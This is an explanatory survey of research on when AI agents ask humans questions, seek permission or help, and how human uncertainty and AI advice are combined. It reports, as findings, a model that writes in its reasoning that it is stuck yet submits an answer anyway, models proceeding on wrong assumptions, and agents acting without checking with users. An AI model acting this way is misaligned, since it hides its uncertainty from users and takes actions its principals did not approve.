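An engineer who receives a vague request has to notice what is missing and ask about it. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI models do this in 300 tasks, half in software engineering and half in writing database queries. The researchers, at Scale AI, took tasks that leading models could mostly solve and removed or obscured three to five pieces of essential information in each. For example, a task might ask for a query that counts "quick pit stops" in motor races without defining "quick". Other tasks contained ambiguous or contradictory requirements.

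The agent could question a simulated colleague, played by another language model. The colleague gave the missing information if a question directly targeted one of the gaps, and otherwise replied "irrelevant question". Most gaps became visible only during the work. In the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 63% of the gaps when it could explore the database, compared with 11% when it had only the written task.

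The table shows how many tasks the models solved in at least one of three attempts, first with all the information and then when they had to ask for it. "Gaps found" is the share of gaps that a model asked about.

| Model | Database tasks: told everything | Had to ask | Gaps found | Software tasks: told everything | Had to ask | Gaps found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 87% | 5% | 15% | 72% | 3% | 26% |
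| GPT-5.4-Pro | 86% | 17% | 23% | 64% | 2% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 34% | 60% | 88% | 7% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 38% | 62% | 69% | 12% | 36% |

The scoring somewhat understates the quality of the models' questions, because a single unresolved gap is enough to fail a task. If a model has an independent 62% chance of asking about each of four gaps, it will ask about all four in only 15% of attempts. Over three attempts, it has a 38% chance of doing so at least once, which happens to match Claude Opus 4.6's result on the database tasks.

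An agent could find every gap by asking about everything, which would waste the colleague's time. Elfeki and colleagues therefore also report a score called Ask-F1, the harmonic mean of the share of gaps found and the share of questions that were relevant. If an agent finds four of five gaps with 50 questions, only four of them relevant, the two shares are 80% and 8%, and its Ask-F1 is 14.5%.

The models failed in different ways. The GPT models mostly went ahead on wrong assumptions and showed no sign of noticing a gap, which resembles a blind spot. Claude Opus 4.6 more often detected the problem but didn't act on it. In 45% of its failures to keep to the request, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck, then submitted an answer anyway. A better detector of blind spots would help with the first kind of failure but not the second.

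Elfeki and colleagues also showed that training can improve this skill. They trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, with a reward of 0.3 points for each relevant question, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and a final reward based on the share of gaps it found. The model then asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also helped with software tasks, and vice versa, although each test set had only 30 tasks.

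Instructions also matter, but one that works well in one tool may do little in another. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) ran the tasks in commercial coding tools, which surround a model with their own instructions and software. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT 5.5, solved 7% of the tasks with its standard settings. This rose to 53% when the researchers gave it a separate tool for asking questions and told it that it would fail if it did not ask. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, rose only from 3% to 15% with its best set of changes. It responded more to a rule against inferring missing requirements from the existing code.

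Newer models score much higher. By early December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 had the best result on Scale Labs' public leaderboard, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, with 80%. Claude Fable 5.2 had 77%, while GPT 5.4 was still below 10%. The spring results therefore do not establish that language models cannot tell when to ask. However, some of the rise may have causes other than better judgement about when to ask. Claude Opus 4.6 has 38% on the leaderboard, but its April results for the two kinds of task average 25%, so the testing conditions may have changed. Two thirds of the tasks are also public, so developers can train their models on similar ones.

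### Which questions are worth asking

A good question is one whose answer could change what the agent does. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) built around this idea 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers or assigning nurses. In each, a person called the operator knows facts that the agent's records lack. For example, the operator may know that a van has to be back by 10:00 when the records list 11:40.

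The researchers used optimization software to calculate how much each hidden fact matters. An agent that has not asked about a fact must choose a single plan for two cases, one in which the fact holds and one in which it does not. The fact's value is the most the agent could lose even with the safest plan. If one plan is best in both cases, the value is zero.

A fact can be bad news and still have no value in this sense. In a task about blending sweets, the best possible profit on the day was $2,800, but it would have appeared to be $3,250 with the outdated price of glucose syrup in the records. The best recipe was the same at either price, so asking about the syrup could not improve the plan. The true price of maltose did change the best recipe, and without knowing it, even the most cautious agent risked falling 9.3% short of the best result.

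Many of the facts that mattered had a "twin", a similar-sounding fact about another object that made no difference to the best plan. An agent that understood its own plan should ask about the fact that mattered and skip its twin. Of the four models Tang and colleagues tested, GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost no questions. The other three (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash) learned 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of the twins. This small preference disappeared on most of the larger tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol asked roughly 11 questions in each of those tasks but learned only 37% of the facts that mattered.

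As a result, 58% of the first plans from GPT-6.1 Sol and up to 98% of those from the other models could not work, compared with 5–28% when the models received every fact at the start. The test is stricter than most offices, though, because the operator answered only questions about specific objects. Asking "Is there anything else I should know?" revealed nothing, while a helpful colleague would probably have mentioned the van.

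Tang and colleagues also compared simulated operators with people, which few of these studies do. Nineteen participants played the operator in 79 sessions, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the agent. After a faulty plan, 43% of the participants' replies rejected it or gave a hint without stating the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% for an ordinary language model playing the operator. People also wrote shorter replies.

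On the same 22 tasks, the agent's first plan was unworkable in 33% of sessions with people and 49% of those with the simulated operator. After up to two revisions, the figures fell to 8% and 6%. The simulation therefore made asking look harder than it was and recovering from a mistake look slightly easier. With both kinds of operator, though, the agent did much better when it had all the facts from the start, which was the main finding. Tang and colleagues used the recorded sessions to build a better simulation for the main tests. It left the correcting fact out of 48% of its replies.

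### Asking too much

These tests mostly found agents that ask too little, but other models ask when they should not. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open-weight models on 2,291 multiple-choice questions. For each question, a model could answer or consult an expert whose accuracy and penalty for use were stated. The best choice follows the single-case rule from learning to defer, with the penalty included.

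In the most extreme condition, a correct answer earned 1 point and waiting for the expert subtracted 1.5. A model that waited could therefore score at most −0.5, while answering wrongly on its own would have scored 0. The models should never have consulted the expert, but they did so on 21% to 94% of the questions. In a wider comparison of 46 models, 16 asked for help more than half the time under similar conditions.

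All seven models consulted the expert more often when they were less confident, but they barely responded to the expert's stated accuracy. When consulting was free and that accuracy rose from 60% to 95%, the rule implied that the share of questions on which they consulted the expert should rise by 42 to 72 percentage points. The actual changes ranged from a drop of 4 points to a rise of 6.

A study by You and colleagues found that the models could read the numbers but often failed to combine them. In a purely numerical version of the task, the models chose the better option only 59% to 69% of the time. When the researchers supplied the expected score of each option, that rate rose to between 83% and nearly 100%. In question answering, however, adding these scores to the prompt made three models' own answers less accurate.

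Taking the decision away from the model worked better. In another test, where the expert was a larger language model, a simple formula outside the model chose between the two answers and scored 0.18 to 0.27 more points per question than the models' own choices. A cruder formula, which used only a model's average accuracy and ignored its confidence on each question, did just as well. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from weighing the points at stake correctly, and little from knowing which questions are hard.

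The findings that models ask for help too rarely in one test and too often in another are compatible, because the tests pose different problems. A coding agent has to notice a gap that nobody has pointed out, whereas the multiple-choice models were explicitly offered help on every question and failed to judge how useful it would be.

### Asking for permission

An agent may know everything it needs for a task and still need permission to act. If a user tells it to clean up the generated files in a folder, it can reasonably move a picture to the bin, since the user can restore it, but it should ask before deleting the picture permanently. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on 156 short scenarios of this kind.

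Every model stopped to ask less often when it carried out a task with simulated tools than when it judged a proposed action. For one model, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. Some of the difference may be harmless, because the models did not see the proposed action when they used the tools and could choose a safer one. But a developer who tests an agent only by asking what it would do is likely to overestimate how often it will check with the user. Rewording the question without changing its meaning also changed how often one model chose to act, by as much as 52.5 percentage points.

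Three of the models also took a test with explicit written rules and scored 97% or more. They struggled with unstated boundaries, on which people also disagree. Pochampally's three human annotators all gave the same answer in only 79 of the 156 scenarios.

The best time for an agent to ask also depends on whether other agents are waiting. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers one person who supervises several agents, such as two coding agents that have both stopped with a question. This is much like the telephone system that had to allow for busy operators, but an agent, unlike a caller, can put its question in the queue early, keep looking for the answer, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer before the person gets to it.

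## Using human uncertainty

Most of the methods so far treat a person's answer as a single label. But people are often unsure, and a machine can learn from that too. Suppose a small, blurred photograph shows either a cat or a dog. "Human uncertainty" about it can mean three things:

- **Disagreement among people.** Of 50 people, 30 say "dog" and 20 say "cat". The split can tell a machine that the picture is ambiguous and which classes look alike, but not who is right.
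- **One person's stated confidence.** She says "dog" and adds that she is 70% sure. This can tell a machine how much weight to give her answer on this picture, if she is well calibrated.
- **One person's known error pattern.** Her record shows that she calls 20% of cats dogs. A machine can use this even if she never says how sure she is, but the figure is an average and may not suit this picture.

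These can come apart. Fifty people may each feel certain and still split 30 to 20.

### Learning from disagreement

An ordinary training set gives each picture one label and discards any disagreement about it. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) instead recorded how people disagreed about the 10,000 test images of CIFAR10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes such as cat, dog, ship and truck. They collected 511,400 judgements from 2,571 people through an online marketplace, or about 51 per image. Mozannar and Sontag later used the resulting dataset, CIFAR10H, in their test of deferral.

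The share of people who chose each class becomes a soft label, and the training loss for one picture is

loss = −Σ (share of people who chose the class) × log(model's probability for the class),

where the sum runs over all the classes. Take the picture with 60% for "dog" and 40% for "cat". A model that gives "dog" 99% has a loss of 1.85, while a model that gives 60% and 40% has a loss of 0.67. If the only label were "dog", the first model's loss would be 0.01 and the second's 0.51. A single label therefore rewards near-certainty even on a picture that divides people.

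Peterson and colleagues trained eight kinds of image network on soft labels and, for comparison, on single correct labels. They then tested the networks on increasingly unfamiliar images. The most unfamiliar set included gazelles as "deer" and zebras as "horses". The table shows accuracy and average loss against the correct labels:

| Test images | Accuracy, single labels | Accuracy, soft labels | Loss, single labels | Loss, soft labels |
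|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 83.5% | 84.5% | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Most unfamiliar | 49.4% | 51.4% | 2.9 | 1.8 |

Accuracy rose by only one or two percentage points, but the loss fell by 29% and 38%. The networks trained on soft labels were much less confident when they were wrong and only slightly less confident when they were right. This is useful for deferral because it makes mistakes easier to detect for a rejector that relies on the model's confidence.

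Perhaps any softening of the labels would have done as well. To find out, Peterson and colleagues took networks that had already learned from 50,000 ordinary images and trained them further with different kinds of label. One alternative, called mixup, blends two pictures and their labels in the same proportions. Another gives every picture in a class the same soft label, the average for that class. They also tried drawing one person's answer at random each time a network saw a picture. These are the losses for one of the eight networks, VGG:

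| Labels in further training | Loss against people's answers | Loss against correct labels | Loss against correct labels, new image set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single correct labels | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.59 |
| Mixup | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average soft label for each class | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.49 |
| Soft label for each picture | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.48 |
| One person's answer, drawn at random | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.47 |

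Soft labels for individual images clearly helped the network predict how people would answer, but class averages were almost as good for predicting the correct labels of new images. In another network, mixup beat the soft labels on new images, with a loss of 0.43 against 0.48. Peterson and colleagues compared these methods by loss, not accuracy, so the small accuracy gains in their first experiment might not depend on human answers.

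They then tested the networks against adversarial attacks, which change an image's pixels slightly to make a network misclassify it. The simpler attack moves all the pixels one small step in the direction that raises the loss. Averaged over the eight networks, accuracy under this attack was about 25% with soft labels and 21% with single labels. Soft labels gave higher accuracy in five networks, lower in two and the same in one. They gave almost no protection against a stronger attack, which repeats the step many times. Accuracy fell to 1% with soft labels and 0% with single labels, although the loss rose more slowly with soft labels.

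Collecting fifty judgements per picture would be expensive for a large training set. However, most of the disagreement in CIFAR10H was in about 30% of the images, so an engineer could collect extra answers only for pictures that seem to divide people.

### Corrections from someone who is unsure

Making a soft label takes many people, but a radiologist usually works alone with a program. *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (Collins, Raman and colleagues, 2023) studies what happens when a single person corrects a model but is unsure of the correction.

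Collins and colleagues study models that work in two stages. In a model that identifies birds, for example, the first stage estimates features that people understand, called concepts, such as wing colour and beak shape. The second stage predicts the species from these concepts. If the model thinks a yellow wing is blue, a person can correct the concept, and the second stage recalculates the species. Earlier researchers usually assumed that the person is always certain and correct. Collins and colleagues let the person enter a probability instead, such as 70% for "yellow".

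They began with simulated doubt. In one task, a model had to count the ones among ten handwritten digits, each a zero or a one. They blended the digits to make them ambiguous and replaced fully confident corrections with uncertain ones. At a doubt level of 0.4, the correction for a one could be anywhere between 0.6 and 1. Even a little doubt made models trained on concepts labelled with full certainty considerably less accurate after corrections, and more doubt lowered their accuracy much more sharply. The same happened with chest X-rays. Training on uncertain concepts restored some of the accuracy, even when the level of doubt in training differed from the user's, but too much doubt in training did harm.

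Real doubt is harder to represent. In an existing collection of bird photographs, annotators had marked their answers as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely". These labels must be converted to numbers before a model can use them, and Collins and colleagues found that the number they chose for "probably" could change accuracy dramatically. The labels also didn't show which other answers an annotator thought possible. Someone who is unsure whether a beak is dagger-like or pointed may be certain that it is not rounded, and a system that spreads her doubt over every possible shape loses that information.

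The researchers therefore built a tool with bars that people could drag to give a probability for each option. They recruited 89 people, who each described 28 features of each of two birds, which produced 4,984 sets of probabilities. Most participants were reasonably well calibrated, though partly because they correctly gave 0% to many rare options. They tended to make small probabilities too small and large ones too large, often by rounding to 0% or 100%.

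The models handled these answers poorly. Some corrections changed the predicted species from wrong to right, while others changed it from right to wrong. The researchers also tried a selection rule that used the correct species to pick the most helpful remaining correction at each step. Accuracy rose quickly at first, but the last corrections lowered it again. Models trained on uncertain concepts did somewhat better.

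People's doubt can also be useful: some of the X-ray annotations were marked "uncertain", and corrections worked better when the system gave these a value above zero than when it treated them as "absent". A doctor who suspects a lesion gives the system more information than one who sees nothing, but the system can use that information only if it can represent the difference.

The results may not carry over to experts. The participants were crowd workers, and about half the birds were ones the models usually got wrong. The participants also never saw what a model did with their answers, so they couldn't learn which corrections helped.

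### Merging an answer with a record of errors

A system can avoid asking people how sure they are by looking at their past mistakes. The combination formula from the opening section does this, and it also works for more than two classes. Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021), in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, use a table called a confusion matrix, which records how often the person gives each answer when each label is correct. If the person answers *i*, the merged probability of label *j* is

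P(j) = C(i, j) × m(j) / Σₖ C(i, k) × m(k),

where C(i, j) is how often she answers *i* when *j* is correct, and m(j) is the model's probability for *j*.

Suppose the model gives a picture 60% for "cat" and 40% for "dog", and the person says "dog". She says "dog" for 90% of dogs and 20% of cats. The merged probability of "dog" is

(0.90 × 0.40) / (0.90 × 0.40 + 0.20 × 0.60) = 0.36 / 0.48 = 0.75.

Her answer multiplies the odds of "dog" over "cat" by 0.90 / 0.20 = 4.5. For the combined answer to be "cat", the model would have to give "cat" a probability of more than about 82%.

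The model's confidence therefore matters as well as its accuracy. If the model is overconfident, the merged answer nearly always follows the model, and if it is underconfident, the merged answer follows the person. Kerrigan and colleagues therefore recalibrate the model's probabilities first. They also have to estimate the confusion matrix, which has 100 entries for ten classes. They start by assuming that the person is mostly right and that her errors are spread evenly, then adjust the entries as they see her answers. Ten labelled examples were enough for the combination to outperform both the person and the model.

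On CIFAR10H, the person was wrong on 4.6% of images, one of the models on 6.1% and the combination on about 2.8%. Kerrigan and colleagues also used photographs in 16 classes with four levels of visual noise. The last column of the table shows how much the person's and the model's answers depend on each other once the correct label is fixed, where zero means they are independent.

| Noise level | Person's error rate | Model's error rate | Merged error rate | Dependence |
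|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 10.0% | 11.1% | 6.0% | 0.12 |
| 95 | 14.1% | 12.6% | 7.9% | 0.17 |
| 110 | 23.0% | 15.5% | 11.6% | 0.23 |
| 125 | 39.8% | 22.1% | 19.6% | 0.31 |

The combination made fewer errors than either the person or the model alone at every noise level. It made 40% fewer errors than the better of the two at the lowest noise level, but only 11% fewer at the highest. The growing dependence may explain some of this decline, but the person also became much less accurate than the model and had less to contribute.

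For the "person" in these tests, Kerrigan and colleagues drew one answer per image at random from those given by the people who had labelled it, so the confusion matrix describes the errors of a crowd rather than an individual. One person's matrix might be more informative if they have consistent habits, but it could also change as they tire or gain experience.

### What the merged probability loses

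Nalisnick and colleagues prove that a merged probability can keep the model's calibration but generally loses the person's. In their analysis, the person's internal probabilities are well calibrated, but the system receives only her answer.

An invented set of 200 scans shows how this happens. The program gives every scan a 75% chance of cancer. The radiologist can distinguish two kinds:

| Kind of scan | Scans | Scans with cancer | How often she says "cancer" |
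|---|---|---|---|
| Clear signs | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| Faint signs | 100 | 60 | 60% |

As in the proof, her answers are random draws from her own probabilities. She says "cancer" on 150 scans, 90 with clear signs and 60 with faint ones. On average, cancer is present in 81 of the 90 and 36 of the 60, or 117 of 150 (78%). Kerrigan and colleagues' formula gives the same 78%. When she says "no cancer", the formula gives a 66% chance that cancer is present.

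The merged probabilities are still calibrated for the program's single group, because they average 75% over all 200 scans. But when she says "cancer", the formula gives 78% for both kinds of scan, although the true figure is 90% for clear signs and 60% for faint ones. She knew the difference, but her one-word answer did not convey it.

Nalisnick and colleagues prove that even the best possible way of combining her answer with the model's output loses her calibration under certain conditions. The main conditions are that the model gives the same output for two kinds of case with different true probabilities, and that she sometimes gives both kinds the same answer. The combined answer can still be more accurate than hers or the model's alone, as it was in Kerrigan and colleagues' tests. But a doctor who needs the actual risk for one patient may get a misleading number.

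The system could recover her knowledge if she answered the same scan many times, since she would say "cancer" nine times out of ten for clear signs and six for faint ones. A real radiologist, though, would remember her earlier answers. Asking for her confidence is more practical, but it brings back the problems Collins and colleagues found. Nalisnick and colleagues also suggest calibrating the model within the groups the person distinguishes, which requires knowing what those groups are.

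### When the same evidence counts twice

Kerrigan and colleagues prove that their formula keeps the model's calibration. The proof assumes that, for any given correct label, the person's groups are independent of the model's, which is doubtful when both classify the same picture.

In the cat and dog example, suppose that 60% of pictures that look exactly like this one show cats and 40% show dogs, so the model's probabilities are exactly right. The person sees only the picture, and she says "dog". Her record of 90% and 20% comes mostly from clearer pictures. On pictures like this one, she is just as likely to say "dog" when the animal is a cat as when it is a dog. Her answer therefore adds no information, and the true chance of a dog is still 40%, but the formula gives 75%.

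Nalisnick and colleagues prove that the formula must give some wrong probabilities whenever the model is perfect and the person's answers are informative overall. Someone who guessed completely at random would cause no error, because her answers would not change the formula's output. A separate model trained to combine the two answers can avoid the error by learning that the person adds nothing to a perfect model.

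*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) models the overlap by treating each member's evidence as the sum of the cues that member sees. For a given correct label, the covariance between the two sums is proportional to the number of shared cues. Suppose each cue doubles the odds of "dog", starting from even odds, and each member sees three cues, two of which they share. With four distinct cues, the correct odds are 16 to 1, or about 94%. A system that treats the members as independent counts six cues and gets 64 to 1, or about 98%.

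People can make the same mistake when they take advice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) analyses a person who treats an AI's agreement as independent confirmation of her own view. When her information overlaps with the AI's, she learns less from its advice and gives too much weight to the information they share.

Nalisnick and colleagues tested the effect of shared evidence by making a model more or less confident without changing its preferred answers. They used the same kind of noisy photographs as Kerrigan and colleagues, with recorded human answers. The best-calibrated version of the model never gave the best results when combined with those answers. This is compatible with the earlier finding that recalibration usually helps, because correcting an overconfident model can improve the results even if another level of confidence would improve them more, perhaps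 by offsetting the double counting.

The next experiment paired a model that classified images of skin lesions with several simulated people. One "person" saw only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location, none of which the model had. With this partner, the best-calibrated model gave the best combination. Another "person" was a copy of the image model, and with this partner the worst-calibrated version gave the most accurate combination. The simulation supports the theory, but a real dermatologist sees both the lesion and the patient, so her evidence would partly overlap with the model's.

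A formula can also account for the overlap. Trick and Rothkopf (2021), in *Bayesian Classifier Fusion with an Explicit Model of Correlation*, estimate how strongly the members' probabilities are correlated and include this in the calculation, with independence as a special case. Their method needs probabilities from every member, though, so a person would have to state her confidence as well as her answer.

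### More complementary, or more like people?

Soft labels teach a model to be unsure where people are unsure. This makes sense when a picture is too blurred for anyone to identify, but less sense when the answer is in the picture and people lack the skill to see it. In Mahmood and colleagues' experiment, people working alone identified only 46% of the dog breeds correctly. A model trained to copy their answers would also reproduce their confusion in the cases where they need help.

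Peterson and colleagues found that soft labels made a network's second choice match people's second choice more often, but they did not test their networks in teams. This similarity could make a network a worse partner, because when it is wrong it may well be wrong in the same way as people. Its lower confidence on mistakes would lead a rejector to ask a person, but that person may be unsure about the same picture.

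Other results suggest that the outcome depends on whether engineers train the AI to imitate human answers or use those answers to find where people need help. In Amin and colleagues' simulation, a model trained only to reproduce people's answers made the team less accurate than the person alone. Hemmer and colleagues' second AI also learned from people's answers, but it was trained to focus on images that people find hard, and it and the participants were rarely both wrong on the selected images.

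The overlap between human and AI errors also varies between tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) sorts the items in several datasets by whether the person, the AI, both or neither was right. It found relatively few items on which a person could correct the AI, but in one dataset, Hidden Agenda, human and AI errors hardly overlapped.

It also matters whose judgement counts as correct. *BayesJudge* (2026) combines ratings from people and language models, using a confusion matrix for each human rater. One test used SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries that three experts and five crowd workers had rated for quality. The table shows how often each version matched each group's verdict:

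| Ratings used | Agreement with experts | Agreement with crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| Language models only | 59.5% | 39.2% |
| People only | 43.7% | 69.1% |
| Both | 65.3% | between the other two |

The combination was complementary when judged by the experts, but worse than the human ratings alone when judged by the crowd workers. The crowd workers' comparison favours the human ratings because crowd workers supplied five of the eight, and their majority dominated the result. But a developer who treated that majority as the truth would conclude that the language models only made things worse, which is the opposite of what the experts' verdicts suggest.

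## What people do with AI advice

When an AI assists a person, she has to decide in each case how much weight to give its answer, whereas a formula that merges their two answers applies the same rule every time.

### Trust, reliance and acceptance

Trust is an attitude, the belief that advice will be good, whereas reliance is behaviour, the extent to which a person's decisions follow the advice. A doctor may say that she trusts a program and still overrule it, or she may follow it without trusting it because patients are waiting. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Researchers call following wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting right advice under-reliance.

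Suppose three doctors each answer 100 yes-or-no questions with advice from a program that is right on 80 of them. A doctor who rejects the advice gives the opposite answer.

| | Right advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | Acceptance rate | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A | 80 | 0 | 80% | 100 |
| Doctor B | 64 | 16 | 80% | 68 |
| Doctor C | 60 | 20 | 80% | 60 |

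All three accept the advice equally often, but only Doctor A gains from having a choice. Doctor B accepts right and wrong advice at the same rate. She would do better to accept all the advice, which would give her 80 correct decisions.

Figures from hospitals have the same weakness. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026), radiologists used an AI to look for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. They agreed with it on 97% of the scans it classified as negative and 84% of those it classified as positive. These rates alone don't show whether radiologists who rejected a positive result were catching a false alarm or dismissing a real clot.

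### The average of 106 experiments

The broadest evidence on whether people and AI do better together comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). Its search for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 found 5,126 papers, of which 74 met the criteria for inclusion. The main criterion was that a paper report the performance of the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. The 74 papers described 106 experiments with 370 separate results.

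To compare such different tasks, they used Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, or typical spread, of the scores. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of −0.23 means the team scored 2.3 points lower on average.

| Comparison | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against the person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
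| Team against its better member | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Against the better member, decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Against the better member, creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Against the better member, person stronger | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Against the better member, AI stronger | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, AI helped people, but the team did worse than its better member would have done alone. The results covered decision tasks, in which people chose from a fixed set of options, and creation tasks, in which they produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image. Only about a tenth of the results came from creation tasks, and the gain there could be due to chance, although the difference between the two kinds of task probably is not (p = 0.006).

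Who was stronger mattered more. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. They point to an earlier study that used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

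Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity*, found a similar pattern among volunteers who label videos of blood vessels in mouse brains as flowing or stalled. Each volunteer judged 150 videos, first alone and then with advice. Novices improved but did not reach the AI's accuracy. The most skilled volunteers could usually tell when to follow the advice, and they held steady or improved. Results varied most among volunteers who were about as accurate as the AI; some improved and others got worse. Volunteers were better at recognising flowing vessels than stalled ones, so they could easily reject the mistakes of an AI that reported too many stalls. They gained more from this AI than from an equally accurate one with a different balance of errors.

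But part of the contrast in the meta-analysis comes from the baseline, which is the score of whichever member does better alone. The person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems. If she is stronger than the AI, the team only has to beat her own unaided score, but if she is weaker, she has to improve on the AI, which means overruling it mostly when it is wrong. People with a stronger AI gained more over their own unaided performance (a g of 0.74) than people with a weaker one, but they still did worse than the AI alone.

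Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference on average. But the results varied so much between experiments that the averages are a poor guide to how any particular team will perform. Vaccaro and colleagues found no sign that journals had favoured studies in which the team beat both members, but warned that researchers may have chosen tasks and set-ups unlike those in real workplaces. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of a task to the person and the AI in advance, and the small average gain in these could be due to chance.

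The search also ended months after ChatGPT appeared, so the average is weak evidence about present-day language models. *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) proposes fitting the AI's role to the same two factors, the task and the relative ability of person and machine, instead of asking people to adapt to whatever the AI can do.

Other results are more favourable. In *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025), radiologists and an AI looked for certain brain tumours on MRI scans without the contrast agent that makes these tumours light up. The study reports that each performed better with the other's support than alone. The radiologists also read 118 cases an hour with the AI and 79 without it, although their speeds varied widely.

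### Explanations that persuade

If an AI gives reasons, a person might be able to spot the bad ones. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* tested this on tasks where people and the AI were about equally accurate, which left room for complementarity. The researchers recruited 1,626 online workers. Some judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or negative, and others answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. After screening, each condition had about 100 participants.

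The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Participants who judged reviews earned a bonus only if they scored above 90%, so they could not get it by copying the AI. Some participants in both tasks saw the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that had most influenced the answer. For logic questions, it was a short argument written by one of the researchers.

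On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time. When they saw the AI's answer and confidence, they were right 89% of the time, better than people or the AI alone. When they also saw an explanation, they were right 88% of the time. On the other two tasks, teams also did better than people or the AI alone, and explanations again didn't significantly improve accuracy.

The reason is that explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the answer was right, but less accurate on beer reviews and logic questions when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled. Book reviews were an exception, perhaps because the AI's mistakes there were so obvious that participants became wary of it.

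The researchers then tried a design in which the AI, when its confidence was low, also showed the argument for its second most likely answer. People agreed with the AI less often on those questions, as intended, but their accuracy did not rise significantly. A person who doubts a wrong answer to a logic question still has to find the right one.

People nevertheless liked explanations. On beer reviews, 70% of participants found the AI useful when it came with explanations of this kind written by a person, compared with 57% when it showed only its confidence. A developer who measured only satisfaction would have chosen the explanations.

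### Radiologists and double counting

The radiologists in a larger experiment made nearly the opposite mistake. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. The radiologists saw the X-rays alone, with the patient's clinical history, with an AI's probabilities, or with both. The AI, CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 X-rays and used only the image. Because many chest conditions have no definitive test, the researchers treated the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the correct answer.

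Each reader's score measured how well the reader's probabilities separated patients with a condition from those without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AI scored 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. An ideal combination of the radiologists' probabilities with the AI's would have scored 0.88.

Seeing the AI's probabilities reduced the average gap between the radiologists' estimates and the AI's by 18.3%, but their accuracy did not improve on average. The clinical history, however, cut their average error by 4%. Distrust probably doesn't explain the lack of improvement, since only 16% of the radiologists thought the AI was inaccurate.

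The flat average concealed gains and losses. The AI's prediction helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and it did harm when the AI's probability was in the middle of the range. It also did harm when the radiologist had been confident, without the AI, that nothing was wrong. Extra information should never hurt someone who uses it correctly, so Agarwal and colleagues looked for the mistakes that would produce this pattern. They found that two together fitted the data best:

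- **Automation neglect.** The radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight compared with their own. By itself this wastes information but does no harm, because their estimates still move in the right direction.
- **Signal dependence neglect.** They treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray. This can move an estimate in the wrong direction.

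An invented patient shows how. Suppose 20% of patients have a certain condition, and the AI gives this one a 40% chance. Since 40% is twice the average, it looks like evidence for the condition. But the radiologist has already noticed a shadow on the X-ray, and the AI usually gives patients with such a shadow 70%. A figure of 40% therefore suggests that this shadow is less worrying than most, and she should lower her own estimate. If she treats the AI's figure as separate evidence, she will instead calculate

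new odds = her odds × (AI's odds / average odds)ᵇ,

where b is the weight she gives to the AI. If she began at 50%, her odds were 1. The AI's odds are 0.4 / 0.6 and the average odds are 0.2 / 0.8, so the ratio is about 2.67. With full weight (b = 1), her estimate rises to 73%. With half weight, it rises to 62%, which is less harmful but still wrong.

Agarwal and colleagues then worked out who should decide each case, given the AI's prediction and the cost of a radiologist's time. For most patients, the best choice was the radiologist alone or the AI alone, and rarely a radiologist who could see the AI's prediction. If the radiologists had combined the evidence correctly, a radiologist with the AI's help would have been the best choice in many more cases.

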